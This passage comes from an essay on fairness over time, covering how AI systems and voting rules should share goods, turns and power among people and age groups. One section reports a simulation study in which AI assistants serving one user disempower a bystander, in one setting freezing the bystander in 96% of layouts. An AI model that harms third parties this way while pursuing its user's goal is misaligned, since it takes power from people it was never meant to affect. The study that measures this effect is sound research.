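| Each person's average monthly total | Scalarised expected returns | Rotate two employees and leave the least experienced above the limit |

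Judging each day separately is the time-slice order, and it leads to something like fixed dominance, with the same person taking the largest dose every day. The other two rows are versions of the complete-lives order. The sacrifice of the least experienced employee is largely due to the shape of the score, which hardly changes once a dose is far above the limit. An inequality-averse score would still change noticeably with further harm to the worst-off person.

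### Comparing running totals

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) formalized these questions in *Remembering to Be Fair*, which they believe is the first work on fairness that depends on a system's past decisions. In their opening example, two countries share 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for the first two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for the last two. The other sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Each country receives 40,000 doses under either plan, but the second plan may seem fairer, especially if early doses prevent illness.

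They call a score timepoint-first if it combines everyone's status at each time into one number and then combines those numbers over time. The time-slice order has this structure. In their examples, however, a person's status is the running total of everything received so far, not only the latest share. The next table compares the two plans with two further schedules that send 20,000 doses to one country at a time. The gaps are in thousands of doses.

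| Monthly schedule | Gap in final totals | Gaps in monthly shipments, added up | Gaps in running totals, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each country | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, B, B | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| A, B, A, B | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| A, B, B, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |

Comparing running totals falls between the complete-lives and time-slice orders. A later shipment can close an earlier gap, but the gap still counts for as long as it lasts. Comparing final totals doesn't separate any of the four schedules, and comparing monthly shipments doesn't separate the three that supply one country at a time. When running totals are compared, country B is further behind, and for longer, under the schedule A, A, B, B.

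For the two-period policies with A and B, the gaps in running totals sum to 0 bits for Equal, 2 for Turns, 3 for Small gap and 6 for fixed dominance at 3 and 1 bits. Turns is therefore less unequal than Small gap, as in the complete-lives order, but more unequal than Equal. Its advantage over Small gap depends on how often we check the totals. If each period lasts twenty years and we check every year, the sums are 800 for Turns and 820 for Small gap.

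Alamdari and colleagues let the designer choose when to check. If we check the vaccine deliveries only every two months, A, B, A, B and A, B, B, A show no gap, but A, A, B, B shows a gap of 40,000 doses halfway through. A philosopher who compares segments of lives faces the same kind of choice in deciding how long a segment is.

A timepoint-first score also reduces each time to a single number, which, as Alamdari and colleagues point out, doesn't show who was ahead. This is why Turns tied with fixed dominance. Under A, B, A, B, country A is ahead after the first and third months, and B never is. Under A, B, B, A, each country is ahead once. The gaps have the same sizes at the same times, so a timepoint-first score that treats the countries alike gives both schedules the same result. Alamdari and colleagues suggest instead adding up how far each person is above or below the average at each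 time, then squaring each person's total and adding the squares across people. By that measure, A, B, B, A is perfectly fair and A, B, A, B isn't. The measure follows the complete-lives order, with running totals in the cells of the table.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, apply the framework to AI systems that serve people with different values. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends. After every ten restaurants, it checks how many times each friend has had their preferred kind so far, and the score is the product of the counts from all the checks. This treats each friend at each check as a separate individual. Multiplying the counts ranks outcomes the same way as adding their logarithms, so it makes no difference whether the counts are combined across friends or across checks first. A footnote mentions the complete-lives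 and time-slice orders as other options.

Alamdari and colleagues tested several kinds of memory in two simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8. The system chooses who gets the doughnut, which goes to waste if that customer is absent. The reward is zero if the doughnut is wasted. Otherwise, it is higher the more doughnuts customers have had so far and the more evenly they have shared them. Some versions of the system stored the full count of doughnuts each customer had received, others stored only how far each count was above the lowest, and others reset the counts to zero whenever they were all equal. Another used a neural network that learned what to retain.

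FairQCM, the method Alamdari and colleagues propose, also learns from imagined histories. After each real step, it calculates what would have followed if the customers had started with slightly different counts, which gives it many more examples. Over ten runs, its average fairness score was higher than those of the other learning methods.

In the second simulation, a bank makes 40 lending decisions among four people in two groups. Members of one group start with a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and members of the other with a 90% chance. Repaying raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. At each step, a larger gap between the numbers of loans the two groups have received so far means a lower fairness score. The bank must earn a profit margin of 10%. FairQCM again achieved the best fairness scores, and every method met the profit target.

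All the learning systems in these simulations had some form of memory, so we can't tell from the results how much worse a system without memory would have done. Both simulations also reward fairness in running totals, so they don't compare the complete-lives order with the time-slice order.

### Forgetting the past gradually

Kumar and Yeoh (2025) tested a system without memory in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*. They distinguish three kinds of fairness. Instantaneous fairness counts only the current allocation, perfect-recall fairness counts everything each person has received, and past-discounted fairness lies between them. At every step, the system multiplies each person's remembered total by a factor γ_p between 0 and 1 and adds the new share, so older shares count for less. With γ_p = 0 the system remembers no past shares, and with γ_p = 1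 it has perfect recall.

In the paper's first example, Alice and Bob repeatedly share a cake and a doughnut. Alice values the cake at 0.2, Bob values it at 0.3, and both value the doughnut at 0.5. In any single round, the best split gives Alice the doughnut and Bob the cake, which maximizes both the total and the smaller share. A system without memory repeats that split every time, so after ten rounds Alice is 2 units ahead. A system with perfect recall starts giving Bob the doughnut often enough to keep their totals close.

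In the second example, Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. A system with perfect recall might then favour Bob heavily until he has caught up, which Kumar and Yeoh think could be unfair to Alice, since Bob wasn't there to share with. Suppose one item worth 0.5 is available at each step and always goes to the person with the lower remembered total. Alice has 5 units when Bob arrives, so with perfect recall he gets the next ten items. With γ_p = 0.9, the system remembers only about 3.26 of Alice's units, and this figure keeps shrinking, so Bob's remembered total passes hers after five items. They then take turns, and Alice keeps about half of her original lead.

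Kumar and Yeoh measure how fast the system forgets by a half-life, the number of steps after which a past share counts half as much. With γ_p = 0.99, the half-life is about 69 steps, because 0.99^69 is about one half. The weights of all past steps add up to at most 100, the same total as if the system counted the last 100 steps fully and ignored everything earlier.

Their main argument for forgetting is that perfect recall needs unbounded memory. If a person can receive up to 1 unit per step, their total after t steps can be anything from 0 to t. A system that rounds totals to whole units has to distinguish about t levels for each person, and about t^n combinations for n people. For ten people, that is roughly 10^20 combinations after 100 steps and 10^40 after 10,000. With past-discounting, a remembered total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ_p), which is 100 units for γ_p = 0.99, so there are never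 more than about 10^20 combinations, however long the system runs. Storing averages instead of totals doesn't help. Although an average stays bounded, the system must also store the number of steps to update it, and that number grows without limit.

The proof covers every possible history, including histories that a fair system would avoid. A score that only penalizes gaps depends only on the differences between people's totals, and these stay small as long as the system keeps people nearly level. The difficulty is learning what to do in many different situations, not storage, since a computer can store the number 10,000 about as easily as 100.

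Kumar and Yeoh tested how serious this is with ten simulated people and two indivisible resources per step. For most people, the benefit from a resource varied at random between 0 and 1 at each step, but for two advantaged people it was always at least 0.8. A system that maximized only total benefit would therefore give the resources to those two almost every time. In training, fairness had a weight of 0.9 and total benefit a weight of 0.1. They used two fairness scores, the lowest individual total and the product of all individual totals. They ran each version ten times, with a million training steps per run, on episodes of between 100 and 10,000 steps.

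The system without memory produced high inequality at every length because it kept choosing the advantaged pair. The system with perfect recall worked well up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the system without memory. The past-discounted systems could learn fair policies at all lengths if γ_p suited the score. A γ_p of 0.9 was enough when the score was the product of totals, but the lowest total needed 0.99 because it changes less often and so gives the system less feedback.

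Kumar and Yeoh judged every version by people's undiscounted totals over the whole episode. Even by this complete-lives standard, systems that forgot did better on long episodes than systems built to remember everything. But the setup favours forgetting. The same ten people are present throughout and the same two always have the advantage, so keeping recent shares level also keeps the totals level. If somebody arrives late, as Bob did, or starts with a large deficit, forgetting leaves part of the gap in place.

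Perfect recall may also have failed partly because it had too little training time. A million steps is 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh observe that some of the weaker systems seemed to be catching up towards the end of training, and they accept that perfect recall should be able to learn given enough time. So the experiment is evidence about what a standard method can learn in a fixed number of steps. It gives no reason to think that old inequalities matter less. Kumar and Yeoh do cite psychological research that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily, but people may be mistaken to do so.

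### Keeping a record of power

All of these studies are about distributing goods or burdens. If we distribute power instead, the time-slice order becomes easier to follow and the complete-lives order becomes harder.

Once the customers have eaten their doughnuts, the state of the shop doesn't show how many each has had. A person's power, by contrast, depends on the current state and on how everybody, including the system, would act from now on. Alamdari and colleagues note that if everybody's status depends only on the current state, and the scores for different times add up like rewards, standard methods can find the best policy without a record of the past. Heitzig and Potham's time-slice objective can take this form. It would need a record only if people's behaviour, or the system's own policy, depended on the past.

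An ordinary learning system can stop observing rewards once it has learned its policy, but a complete-lives system would have to keep measuring power after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out that researchers had overlooked this requirement for systems that rely on running totals. In the paper's example, chance gives 4 units to one of two parties, the system then gives 4 units to either party, and the score is the lower of the two totals. A system with a record of the first share always gives to the other party and scores 4. Without that record, it gives to the party that already has 4 units half the time, which scores 0, so its average is 2.

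Vamplew and Foale suggest that a system without access to the true rewards could use estimates. But an estimate based on averages would credit each party with 2 units after the first step, which wouldn't show which one needs help. Vamplew and Foale then add a safe option that gives both parties 3 units. A system trained with true records would still take the gamble once it had to rely on estimates, and would average 2, whereas a system trained with estimates from the start would choose the safe option and score 3.

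This matters for power because a system can only estimate how many bits of power people have. If those estimates are poor, a designer should train the system with equally poor estimates. Such a system may keep people's power equal throughout, because it can't rely on its record of past shares to make up for inequalities later.

A record of power also affects the power it measures. In the earlier example with turns of ten steps, B's power while waiting includes B's next turn. If B will get that turn only because the system's record shows that B is owed one, deleting the record lowers B's power immediately. A doughnut system can treat past shares as fixed when it calculates the value of the next doughnut, but a power system would have to calculate people's power and its own policy together.

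Past-discounting would limit how much later power can make up for earlier power. Suppose A has 3 bits and B has 1 for twenty years, and the system updates its record every month with γ_p = 0.99. A's actual lead is then 480 bit-months, but the system's record shows only about 182. If the positions then reverse, the recorded lead disappears after about five and a half years, when B has made up little more than a quarter of the actual deficit.

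A longer half-life would preserve more of B's claim. A half-life of twenty years with monthly steps requires a γ_p of about 0.997, which is equivalent to counting about 350 steps fully. Kumar and Yeoh's systems could learn with memories of that length. With daily steps, the same half-life is equivalent to counting about 10,500 steps fully, ten times the longest discounted memory they tested.

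## One AI assistant shared by people who disagree

An AI assistant that works for one person can take power away from someone else without anybody intending it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to plan its work. They call this effect bystander disempowerment.

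Their measure, effective empowerment, is the amount of information that a person's next few actions carry about the state that follows. If all the actions lead to the same state, empowerment is zero. This is narrower than power as used so far, because it covers only what a person's own next few actions can change. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's empowerment, added up over an episode and with later steps counting less, is lower than it would be if a reference assistant took its place. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

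Yang and colleagues ran the experiments on five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. A simulated user and bystander walk towards goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached, and only the assistant can move boxes. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They trained one kind of assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to pursue the user's inferred goal. Neither kind's reward depended on what happened to the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

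| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant freezes the bystander because the bystander's movements get in the user's way. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it has less reason to interfere.

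The percentages also depend on which assistant the trained one is compared with. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant doesn't move the box because doing so wouldn't help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so the trained one counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander has lost nothing compared with having no assistant. And since the people are simulated and never adapt, we can't infer from the figures how often real assistants disempower bystanders.

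Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximizes the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 further layouts, the assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. Maximizing the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Like any plain sum, this objective is also unaffected by whether the same person always loses out.

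Suppose the assistant works for A in period 1 and for B in period 2, so B is the bystander first, then A. If helping one person leaves the other worse off, taking turns should produce alternating dominance. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues studied only assistants that keep the same user. The turns may also differ in value. An assistant that can push boxes but not pull them might wedge one into a corner for A's benefit and be unable to get it out for B in period 2.

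### Ten days, six against four

Ten neighbours share a robot that can do one job a day. Six always want it to work in the garden, and the other four always want it to repair bicycles. Under majority rule it gardens every day. The neighbours could instead agree to split every ten days into six of gardening and four of repairs, or five of each. Or they could draw a name at random each morning and let that person choose, which gives the garden a 60% chance each day.

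The table counts the days on which people get their way. A satisfied person-day is one person getting their way on one day. Each gap is between one of the six and one of the four.

| Rule | Each of the six | Each of the four | Gap over ten days | Daily gaps, added up | Satisfied person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Six days to four | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 52 |
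| Five days to five | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Daily draw (averages) | 6 | 4 | 2.9 | 10 | 52 |

Every day, one side gets its way and the other doesn't, so the daily gaps add up to 10 whatever the rule. In the time-slice order, rules can then differ only in how many people they satisfy each day, which is six on a gardening day and four on a repair day. Any score that treats people alike within a day and rises when more of them are satisfied will be highest if the robot gardens every day. So if we measure getting one's way, the time-slice order leads to majority rule.

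In the complete-lives order, the result depends on how averse we are to inequality. With no aversion, we add up satisfied person-days, and majority rule is again best. If the score is the product of all ten people's totals, a split of six days to four is best, at about 11.9 million, compared with 9.8 million for five to five and 9.5 million for seven to three. If only the lowest total matters, five to five is best.

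Under the proportional schedule, people therefore don't get their way equally often, since each of the six is satisfied on two more days than each of the four. The argument for the schedule is that each of the ten people gets one of the ten days, and the six happen to want the same thing.

### An equal say and getting one's way

Suppose the neighbours take turns choosing the job, one person a day. The robot again spends six days in the garden and four on bicycles. Counting only the current day's job, the person choosing has 1 bit of power because they can have either job, and the other nine have 0 bits because they have no influence that day. Over ten days everybody has a total of 1 bit, so power is perfectly equal under the complete-lives order, but under the time-slice order one person is ahead of nine others every day.

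Under majority rule everybody has an equal vote. But if ties go to the garden, nobody can change the result alone, because even if one of the six switched sides, the vote would be five to five and the robot would still garden. All ten people therefore have 0 bits of power every day, and both orders give perfect equality of power even though four people never get their way.

This happens because power covers what people could attain, regardless of what they want. Any one of the four would get gardening if they wanted it, just as any one of the six would. The inequality appears when we measure groups instead of individuals. The six acting together can get either job, so they have 1 bit of power, while the four acting together have 0. This is fixed dominance, but a table with one row per person doesn't show it. A designer who wants to protect permanent minorities has to add rows for groups or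 keep a record of who gets their way.

Each morning's draw gives everyone a one-in-ten chance of choosing. Before the draw, people are equal on that day and over the ten days. After it, one person has 1 bit and nine have 0, as when they take turns. The time-slice order therefore favours the draw over taking turns only if we measure people's chances before the draw. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give the draw a lower score because it is unreliable. With ζ = 2 and the two jobs as the only goals, each of the six has about −0.71 bits before the draw and each of the four about −0.62, less than the 0 bits everyone has under majority rule.

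A draw can also give very uneven results over ten days. The four get two days or fewer in about one run in six, and any given person has a 35% chance of never choosing. If the draws continue, these imbalances shrink as a proportion of the total, whereas the imbalance from a single coin toss for permanent dominance does not. Over 1,000 days, the four will usually get between 37% and 43% of the days. People who will share an assistant for years therefore have less reason to worry about bad luck than people who will share it for a week.

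### Voting with a record of past decisions

A six-to-four schedule works only when the two sides never change. If the robot's possible jobs differ from day to day, so do the alliances, and nobody can draw up the schedule in advance. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner (2020) proposed voting rules for this situation that take past decisions into account. In each round, voters approve one or more options, and the rule gives more weight to voters who have got their way less often.

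The rules are meant to solve the problem of permanent minorities. Under ordinary voting, a fixed group of 51% that always agrees will win every vote, as Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. The group doesn't have to be a majority. In an example from Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, a third of a group of friends always vote for pizza, and everyone else hates pizza but can't agree on an alternative. Lackner and Maly (2021) warn in *Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens* that people who lose every vote may eventually stop taking part.

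One of Lackner's rules, Perpetual PAV, gives each person a weight of 1/(1 + s), where s is the number of past decisions that went their way. The option whose supporters have the largest combined weight wins. Here is the rule applied to the neighbours, with ties going to the garden.

| Day | Weight of each of the six | Combined weight for the garden | Weight of each of the four | Combined weight for bicycles | Job |
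|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | Garden |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Bicycles |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 | 2 | Garden |
| 4 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | Garden (tie) |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 2 | Bicycles |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.33 | Garden |

After ten days the robot has gardened six times and repaired bicycles four times. Another of Lackner's rules, Perpetual Equality, gives priority to those who have got their way least often. Under that rule, the robot would alternate between the two jobs and do each on five of the ten days.

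Somebody who controls the agenda could exploit a weakness in Perpetual PAV. Suppose the neighbours first make ten decisions on which they all agree. Everybody's weight falls to 1/11, and each further win lowers it by much less than before. The four then get their first win on the seventh disputed decision instead of the second. Perpetual PAV also sets no limit on how long a losing streak can last.

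Of the eight rules that Lackner compared, only Perpetual Consensus avoids both problems and is proportional in simple cases like this one. Everybody starts with 1 point and gains another after each decision. The winners lose as many points in total as there are voters, split equally among them. When the six win, each loses 10/6 points, and when the four win, each loses 10/4. After three days of gardening and two of repairs, everybody is back at 1 point. After a unanimous decision, each person loses the 1 point they gain, so nobody's total changes.

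Whether a rule is proportional also depends on what it records. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) cites Lackner and Maly's proof that no rule of this kind can be proportional if people's weights depend only on how often they have lost. Perpetual PAV instead counts how often they have won.

Lackner also compared the rules with a lottery. In each of 10,000 simulations, 20 voters in groups of 6 and 14 made 20 decisions, each with five new options. For each decision, the lottery put the voters in a random order and let them narrow down the options one after another. It did worse than most of the rules that use a record of past decisions, both in how many voters received a fair share and in how evenly influence was spread. Lackner thinks the small number of decisions may explain this.

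A record gives people a reason to misrepresent what they want. If an option is certain to win, somebody who likes it can vote against it, still get it, and be recorded as a loser who deserves more weight next time. Borodin and Lueger prove that nobody gains by lying if people instead take turns deciding in a fixed order, because each person's vote matters only on their own turn. Taking turns also comes close to proportionality in the long run. After q full rotations, any group has at least q/(q + 1) of what strict proportionality would require, or about 91% after ten rotations. But the result can be far from proportional early on. If the six neighbours who like gardening go first, the other four get nothing for six days.

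### What proportionality guarantees and costs

Later work extends the guarantee to groups that nobody has identified in advance. Chandak and colleagues require that any group making up α% of the voters, if its members can agree on an option every time, should be satisfied with at least α% of decisions (rounded down). In the weaker version, a decision counts for the group if any member approves of it. Suppose the four neighbours all want bicycle repairs, and each would also welcome a different job that the others don't care about. Doing each of those four jobs once gives the group its four days, although each member is happy on only one. The stronger version requires at least one member to be happy on four days, but it still guarantees the other three very little.

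Chandak and colleagues show that a rule that decides round by round, without knowing the future, can meet the weaker version, even when the guarantee also covers groups that agree only some of the time and are therefore owed a smaller share. Meeting the stronger version of that wider guarantee requires knowing everybody's preferences for all rounds in advance.

They also tried the rules on AI models that stand in for people. They trained a model for each country on its residents' answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, then had the models vote on new dilemmas. Unless the models already largely agreed, proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly across countries than a single model trained on everybody's answers did.

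Proportionality usually reduces total satisfaction. For the neighbours the loss is small, from 60 person-days to 52, but it can be much larger. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) studies the worst cases. In an example based on Teh's construction, ten people out of 100 share a favourite option, while each of the other 90 has a different favourite. Choosing the shared favourite every time satisfies ten people per decision, or 1,000 over 100 decisions. If everybody must get their way at least once, 90 of the decisions satisfy only one person each, and the total drops to 190.

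With 1,000 decisions, guaranteeing each of the 90 people one win still uses only 90 decisions, so the total is 9,190 out of a possible 10,000. Proportional shares give each of them ten decisions, which reduces the total to 1,900. Teh proves more generally that as the number of decisions grows, the fraction of the total lost to the one-win guarantee shrinks to zero, but the fraction lost to proportional shares can remain large. A designer who only wants to prevent permanent exclusion can therefore do so with little loss if the assistant will be in use for a long time.

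These results assume that every decision matters equally, that a person either gets their way or doesn't, and that the group of voters is fixed. Lackner left open how to treat people who join late or miss some votes, and *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) considers letting AI delegates vote for absent voters.

### Fair each day and fair overall

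So far we have had to choose between fairness at each moment and fairness over time, because the robot does one indivisible job a day. In *Temporal Fair Division*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) ask when we can have both if there are several things to hand out each day. They distinguish fairness within each day, fairness over the whole period, and fairness of the running totals after every day. Their planner knows in advance what will arrive and how much each person will value it.

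Exact fairness is often impossible with indivisible goods, so they mostly use a standard called envy-freeness up to one good. It allows someone to prefer another person's share only if removing some single good from that share would end the preference. Suppose A and B share the robot for three equally useful hours a day. A gets two hours on odd days and one on even days, and B gets the rest. The daily shares meet the standard because removing one hour from the larger share makes them equal. The running totals never differ by more than an hour, and they are equal after every second day.

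For two people, Cookson and colleagues prove that a planner can always satisfy the standard both on each day and in the running totals, even when the goods change and the two people value them differently. The planner prepares two acceptable divisions for each day, one better for A and the other better for B, so that the envy from one cancels the envy from the other. The planner picks whichever favours the person who is currently envious. If both end up envious, the planner swaps all the divisions since they were last even, which is possible only because nothing has been handed out yet.

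With more people, the guarantees are weaker. A planner can still satisfy the standard on each day and bring everybody within one good of a proportional share by the end. But for three or more people with different tastes, it is sometimes impossible to keep the running totals envy-free up to one good after every day, even if the planner ignores fairness within each day. When Cookson and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether this can always be done if the same goods arrive every day. In *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling*, Choi and Li (2026) show that it can if the planner also has a scheduling buffer at least half as large as the number of people.

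None of this helps the neighbours if the robot does one job a day. Giving one person the whole day always meets the daily standard, because the day's job is the only good, and removing it leaves nothing to envy. A designer can do more by dividing the assistant's time more finely. If the robot can do ten one-hour jobs a day, it can spend six hours in the garden and four on bicycles every day, and nobody has to wait for a turn.

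When an assistant serves everyone every day but some wait longer than others, the order of the queue needs to be fair. The simplest rotation moves the last person to the front each day. With six people, those who start fourth and fifth are in the back half of the queue on both of the first two days. In *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations*, Adams and Segal-Halevi (2026) look for rotations that stay balanced after every day. After four days, for example, everyone should have been in the front half at least twice. They found such rotations for every group of three to eleven people, but proved that none exists for twelve or for any number above 108. A weaker condition, which considers only each person's best position so far, can be met for groups of any size.

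Stricter standards for running totals can be impossible to meet even in simple cases. Choi and Li (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints*, require that envy disappear whichever good we remove, including the least valuable. Suppose two people agree on the value of three goods that arrive one per day. The first two are worth 1 each and the third is worth 100. After two days each person must have one small good, and on the third day one of them also gets the large one. Removing the small good from that person's share leaves a gap of 100 to 1. Making the third good more valuable widens the gap without limit, so no method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of this kind of fairness.

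Choi and Li have a method that works when each person either wants a good or doesn't, and at least one person wants each good. The method reassigns earlier goods whenever a later one causes a problem. A planner can do that before carrying out the plan, but an assistant can't reassign a day it has already spent working for someone.

The more lenient standard accepts the division of 101 against 1 because it lets us remove the large good. This does little harm when the goods are hours of a robot's time, but it is much harder to accept when one decision outweighs all the others. For example, if the neighbours' assistant will decide only once whether to replace the garden with a workshop, the side that loses that decision could win every later vote about daily jobs and still have less power than the other side.

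## Power that rises and falls with age

Age groups take turns, but while neighbours who share a robot can take turns every day, each age group's turn lasts for decades and comes only once. The standard example is McKerlie's Unequal City, which Bidadanure (2016) discusses in *Making sense of age-group justice*. Old people there live in miserable, overcrowded retirement homes, while the young live in comfortable homes. The old lived just as well when they were young, and the young will end up in the same bad retirement homes. Everybody's life as a whole is equally good, yet many people find the city unjust. Wagland, in *Social Injustice*, reports Geoffrey Cupit's point that anyone who thinks age discrimination is wrong must think there is something wrong with taking turns.

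To restate the case in terms of power, suppose an AI system decides how much housing, training and transport people of each age can use, and so how many goals they can reach. Adult life lasts from 20 to 80 and has three twenty-year stages. The system gives each person 1 bit of power in youth, 3 in middle age and 1 in old age.

Every completed life contains 5 bits, so there is no inequality under the complete-lives order. But at any moment, a middle-aged person has 3 bits while a young or old person has 1. For one person from each age group, the time-slice score (total bits minus half the gap between each pair) is 3. It would be 5 if all three had a steady 1.67 bits.

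Unlike the Unequal City, this allocation leaves people weak at both ends of adult life. Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether we would react differently to the city if the young were badly off and could look forward to something better. If so, we may be reacting partly to the order of good and bad times within a life. Here the young and the old both have 1 bit and face the same gap, so anyone who objects only on behalf of the old needs a further reason, such as the fact that their best years are over.

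### What a prudent person would choose

Daniels (1983), in *Justice between Age Groups*, argues that unequal treatment by age differs from unequal treatment by race or sex, because people grow old but don't usually change race or sex. If an institution takes from the young and gives to the old for long enough, it moves resources from one stage of each life to another. His example is health insurance. In 1977, people over 65 made up 10.8% of the US population but accounted for 29% of spending on personal medical services. Young people who helped pay for this were in effect saving for their own old age.

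Daniels therefore asks how a prudent person would spread resources over a single life. Real people's answers would depend on their present age, health and wealth, so he imagines someone who knows neither these things nor what they will value. This person has no reason to favour one stage over another, and knows they may want to change their plans later. Daniels concludes they would protect a normal range of opportunities at every stage. The normal range for an age is the set of plans that reasonable people in that society are likely to make for that part of life.

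A prudent person might still accept some age limits. Daniels compares two ways to ration expensive life-extending treatments. The first offers several kinds of treatment, but only to people aged 70 or under. The second allocates treatment by medical need alone, which means offering fewer kinds or holding a lottery. He thinks prudence favours the age limit when resources are scarce enough, because it improves everyone's chance of reaching a normal lifespan, but he is less sure of this than of the rest of his argument.

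It is harder to say whether a prudent person would accept 1, 3 and 1 bits. Daniels imagines a "social indenture" in which people work for a bare living from age 20 to 30, acquire no property and receive an annuity later. If the annuity is high enough, we may be unable to call the arrangement imprudent. But he suggests that the arrangement may restrict liberties too severely, and that liberty may be a good that people shouldn't have to save for later. Power in bits resembles liberty more than income, since it consists of what a person can do at a given age.

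The philosopher Nancy Jecker objects that the idea of a normal range derives what people ought to have from what they already have, as Bidadanure (2023) recounts in her reply to critics, *Justice Across Ages*. If an AI system has left old people with two attainable goals for generations, two goals will be normal for the old, and the allocation will meet a standard that it created. Bidadanure's own version of the normal range adds an absolute minimum, and she wants people of all ages to take part in deciding which opportunities matter.

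In *Justice and the Elderly*, McKerlie expects prudence to leave the very old with much less than we think they should have, because resources often do less good in extreme old age and many people don't live long enough to use them. If six people in ten reach old age, one bit of power reserved for that stage adds only 0.6 bits to the average life, while one bit in youth adds a full bit. Someone who wanted the highest expected total would therefore reserve nothing for old age.

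The lifetime formula in Heitzig and Potham's appendix measures a life differently, penalizing uneven power. With η = 1 and no discounting, it gives −0.17 for a life with 1, 3 and 1 bits of power and 0.08 for a life with a steady 1.67 bits. By that measure, a prudent person who was sure of living to 80 would reject the AI system's allocation.

McKerlie also thinks a choice within one life is the wrong model for a choice between people. If an extra bit does the most good in middle age, that is a reason for a person to have it then rather than at another age. Between two people who are alive now, the same reasoning would give the bit to a middle-aged person who has 3 bits rather than an old person who has 1. Fairness between age groups would then be only efficiency. Daniels can answer that the old person benefited from the same rule in middle age, but this is true only if the rule already existed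 then.

### Priority for people who are weak now

McKerlie would instead apply a value such as equality or priority directly to the stages of different people's lives. If old people are badly off now, that is a reason to help them, whatever a prudent person would have set aside for old age. McKerlie thinks considerations about whole lives will often outweigh this reason, but they don't remove it.

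The sum of square roots rises more when an old person with 1 bit gains half a bit than when a middle-aged person with 3 bits does. But it rises equally whether the half bit goes to an old person or a young person with 1 bit. Priority for lifetimes doesn't break this tie, since the young person and the old person will both complete their lives with 5 bits. On McKerlie's view, low power in youth is therefore as bad as low power in old age.

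Davies (2018), in *Health(care) and the Temporal Subject*, argues that such claims exist, even if they are weak. Adali and Bilal both live to 80. On a scale where 1 stands for a year in full health, Adali has 0.2 a year until 40, when treatment raises her to 0.8. Bilal has 1 a year until an accident at 40 leaves him with 0.1. Their lifetime totals are 40 for Adali and 44 for Bilal, so if doctors could help only one of them from age 40, all lifetime considerations would favour Adali. Yet Bilal faces forty years of terrible health, and if that gives him any claim to priority, the claim can't come from his lifetime total. Davies also defends a right to have enough at each moment, alongside claims based on whole lives.

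The example relies on serious illness, but a person with 1 bit of power may be healthy. Cass describes a closer case, a society that denies freedom of speech only to the old. Younger people can make themselves heard more easily without the competition, so their freedom is worth more, and over a whole life everybody has the same amount. Cass still objects that extra influence at 30 doesn't make up for enforced silence at 70, because people need to form and revise their aims at every age.

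This supports a minimum at each age, but not necessarily equality above it. Bidadanure replies to Cass that concern about people falling too low doesn't explain what is wrong with the gap. She objects to silencing the old mainly because they could no longer relate to others as equals.

### Relations between the young and the old

Bidadanure agrees with McKerlie that there is something wrong with the Unequal City. But she rejects simultaneous segments as the unit of fairness, because their arbitrary length can determine who seems to deserve compensation. Suppose that in every twenty-year stage A has 4 bits for the first decade and 1 for the second, while B has 1 and then 3. Over twenty years A averages 2.5 bits and B averages 2, so B seems to deserve compensation. Giving B an extra bit in the second decade would make the averages equal, but it would also widen B's lead in that decade from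 2 bits to 3.

Whole lives seem less arbitrary to her because compensation and responsibility both depend on what happened earlier. She quotes McKerlie's admission that the alternatives seem to be an arbitrary stretch of time or a single moment, which leads to implausible results.

A single moment is a more reasonable unit for power, because a person's power at one moment can include the ability to reach goals many years away. The designer's choice of how much to discount those goals is still somewhat arbitrary.

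Bidadanure responds by adding relational equality to the complete-lives view. The old people in the city live apart from everybody else, who may come to exclude them or regard them as inferior. Periods of domination or exclusion don't cancel out when people change places. Her full account requires fair shares over whole lives, prudent planning within each life, and equal relations between age groups at all times. It also protects young adults. She cites a European comparison in which British people in their twenties came last for being viewed with respect.

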